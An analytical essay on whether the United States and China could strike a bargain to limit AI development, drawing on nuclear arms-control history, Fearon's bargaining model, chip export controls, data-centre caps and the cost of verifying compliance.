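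Stafford and Trager compare the deal to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear power. In their account, the superpowers added guarantees of that help after other countries objected to a permanent division between nuclear "haves" and "have-nots". The superpowers took these objections seriously because several of those countries could have built a bomb within a few years.

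But this deal is not a mutual bargain, because the laggard stops while the leader continues until it reaches transformative AI. China would have to accept permanent second place, which Goldstein and Salib expect it to refuse.

### What Soviet parity does and does not explain

People usually cite the Cold War as evidence that rivals agree to limits only as equals, and the dates fit fairly well. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed international control of atomic energy and offered to give up its weapons once the controls were in place. Moscow refused and tested its own bomb three years later. In January 1964, when the United States had several times as many missiles as the Soviet Union, President Johnson proposed freezing the number of long-range bombers and missiles, and Moscow refused again. The two countries opened talks on limiting these weapons in November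 1969, when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up in land-based missiles, and signed the first agreements in 1972.

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere and set up a hotline, although the United States had more than six times as many warheads. Neither measure kept the Soviet Union from catching up, since both countries could keep building weapons and testing them underground. The pattern suggests that a weaker power may accept rules about conduct early but resist limits on its strength until it has caught up. China's record on AI so far is similar.

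The United States and the Soviet Union also negotiated over what counted as equality. Their 1972 agreement let the Soviet Union keep about 1,600 land-based missile launchers to America's 1,054, because the Americans were ahead in bombers and in missiles with several warheads. An AI agreement could likewise balance America's advantage in chips against Chinese strengths such as electricity supply.

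In the 1960s, spy satellites began to let each country count the other's missile sites without sending inspectors. Parity and verification arrived in the same decade, so their effects are hard to separate. Warhead numbers kept growing after parity, until the late 1980s, as Stafford and Trager note. The START I treaty of 1991 then limited each side to about 6,000 deployed warheads.

Equality between two powers might be less stable in AI than in nuclear weapons. Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to destroy its enemy, the ability to do it twice adds little, so it can stop building. But AI might become more valuable with each advance, and two equal powers would each have a strong reason to try for a lead.

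### Promises that outlast a change in strength

A bargain also has to survive changes in the balance of power after the two governments sign it. China's chip shortage will probably get worse before it eases. That gives Beijing a reason to settle soon, but also to worry that a stronger United States would later demand better terms. Fearon showed that this worry can cause a war even when neither government misjudges the other, because the declining country would rather fight now than accept a worse peace once its rival has grown stronger.

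Let the rising country's chance of winning a war go from p₁ this year to p₂ next year and stay there. Let c be what a war would cost the declining country, measured against the value of everything in dispute for one year, and let δ be the weight it puts on next year relative to this one. In Fearon's model, it attacks now if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Take δ = 0.9 and p₁ = 0.8. If p₂ is 0.85, the left side is negative and peace holds whatever war costs. If p₂ is 0.95, the declining country attacks unless c is at least 5.5. Powell (2006) likewise finds that large, rapid shifts in power break bargains. Recursive self-improvement could produce such a shift, and a limit on both countries' AI would help prevent it.

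Chips are an awkward concession to offer because they are also a source of power. Fearon describes the same problem with strategic territory. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands, largely because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. In the AI model, a shipment of chips to China raises p, and China could use its stronger position to renegotiate the deal.

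Fearon adds that this blocks an agreement only if even the smallest possible concession would produce a sudden jump in power. Chips are better to bargain with than islands because they come in small batches, which Washington could release in instalments while China kept its side of the agreement.

### What Washington could offer

China's requests in the 2025 trade talks give some indication of what it wants. According to the consultancy RANE (2025), China insisted that any deal cover high-bandwidth memory and pressed Washington to lift controls on chip-design software. Memory is the main obstacle to Huawei's chip production, so Beijing was seeking help making its own chips as well as access to American ones.

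Relief of this kind would be hard to take back. Washington can stop shipping H200s or cut off a rented data centre in a day, but it cannot remove what Chinese engineers have learned or the chips they have already built. Beijing would trust relief more if it were more permanent, but Washington would also be giving more away.

Relief from chip controls has a poor record when Washington can withdraw it. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes the decision to allow H20 sales in 2025 as an attempt to return to conditions before October 2022, which did not fit Beijing's drive for self-reliance. A month later, Fortune (2025) observed that Trump seemed to be using the controls for economic dealmaking. According to The News International's *Trump says only older US chips should go to China* (2026), he said on 20 November 2026, just after his trip to Asia, that only older chips should go to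 China and that he would not mind if none did, while his administration was negotiating a "very comprehensive deal". Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, still describes American policy as poised between deal-making and strict enforcement, and considers something in between most likely.

A Chinese negotiator could not plan around US chip licensing policy. A treaty would be harder to abandon, but it needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. China's hold over critical minerals may be a more practical guarantee, because Beijing could respond to a chip cutoff by withholding minerals, and both governments would know it. The trade truce already depends on a similar threat.

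Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, argues that the two governments should keep AI safety talks separate from their economic contest and aim only to understand each other's fears and precautions. She notes that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster had warned that safety talks might become another attempt at containment. Including chips in the talks would make that suspicion easier to believe.

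This is good advice for incident hotlines and shared testing methods, which involve little sacrifice and need no concession in return. It is harder to follow for a limit on capability, because China would want something in return for giving up its chance of winning, and it most wants Washington to change the export controls.

Washington could also offer smaller concessions. During the Cold War it shared technology with the Soviet Union for permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. RAND considers this a precedent for AI but warns that safety research often improves capability too. For example, studies of how models work internally have inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to developers short of chips. RAND suggests starting with risk management, definitions of dangerous capabilities and incident reporting, where China's own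 rules have given it experience that Americans could learn from. None of this would compensate China for accepting a cap, but it could build the working relationships that a larger deal would need.

Researchers have also begun to simulate such exchanges with AI agents. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models predict a policy's effects, with the October 2022 chip controls as a running example. Agents play the companies and governments affected by a policy. Each has some evidence that the others lack and proposes joint action to named partners, stating what it offers and what it needs in return. But dividing the work among agents predicted who would gain or lose no better than further training a single model on the historical record. Because the study tests AI agents in these roles, it is not evidence of what Washington and Beijing would do.

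### Capping data centres

One proposal would limit electricity, which avoids the problem of measuring AI capability. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post from August 2026, calls for the United States and China to cap the gigawatts of new data centres each can build. It argues that recursive self-improvement needs huge amounts of new capacity, so even a crude limit would delay it significantly.

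The post models its verification scheme on nuclear inspections. Each country would declare its largest data centres, which satellites can find by their size and heat. Inspectors would keep accounts of chips and memory, whose supply chains pass through only a few companies, and would visit declared sites, sometimes at short notice.

A cap on additions might also help settle the argument about equality, because China would start behind but the treaty would narrow the relative gap. Suppose the United States has seven units of compute and China has one, and each may add one unit a year. The United States would go from having seven times as much compute as China to four times as much after one year and twice as much after five.

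However, the amount of compute a gigawatt can support depends on the chips it powers. Nvidia's chips do more work per unit of electricity than Huawei's, so equal limits on power would favour the United States for as long as China could not buy Nvidia's. The cap would also take away one of China's advantages, its ability to build power stations quickly. Beijing would therefore have good reason to ask for better chips as part of such a deal.

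Neither chip controls nor a cap on new data centres would affect models that already exist. As *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out, the controls cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained. Developers would also keep finding ways to do more with the same compute, so the two governments would have to lower the cap over time or add limits on training.

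### Checking that both sides comply

Leicht and Singer report that nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies have called for tools that would allow deliberate pacing. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

The controls make it harder to account for chips under a treaty, because accounting works only if each country declares what it has. Smugglers may have supplied a third of China's stock, so an honest Chinese declaration would give American prosecutors evidence of smuggling. Washington would probably have to promise an amnesty for chips already in China. Otherwise, Beijing would have a reason to hide them even if it intended to comply with the treaty.

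The compute gap also determines which country would face more monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips and China threatens war unless American development slows. Most of the monitoring takes place in the United States because China has so little compute. In return for accepting its position, China might receive the previous generation of AI models or a share of the economic gains. American companies would have to let China inspect their most valuable facilities, which might expose secrets that would help China catch up or attack them.

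Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses an economic model to study how long a pause could last. In its main example, the "follower", which represents China, is six months behind the leader and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, these ideas run out as the follower catches up, so closing the gap takes twelve months. That gives the leader time to detect a secret advance and respond.

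The time a cheating follower would need to catch up shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding compute. By the 24th month, it is under six months. With less warning, the countries need more monitoring, which eventually costs more than the deal is worth to them. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the deal to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out the deal from the start. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would have the two countries pause for five years.

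These figures depend on assumed payoffs and on compute doubling every six months, so they are not a forecast. But they show why a cap on new data centres would complement a pause on training. If compute stopped growing, the time available to respond would no longer shrink.

A smaller compute gap may make a deal easier for Beijing to sign, but it may also make the deal harder for both countries to enforce. A follower six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months instead of twelve if it had as much compute as the leader, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If Washington relaxed the chip controls as part of a bargain, it would need much better inspections in place before the chips arrived.
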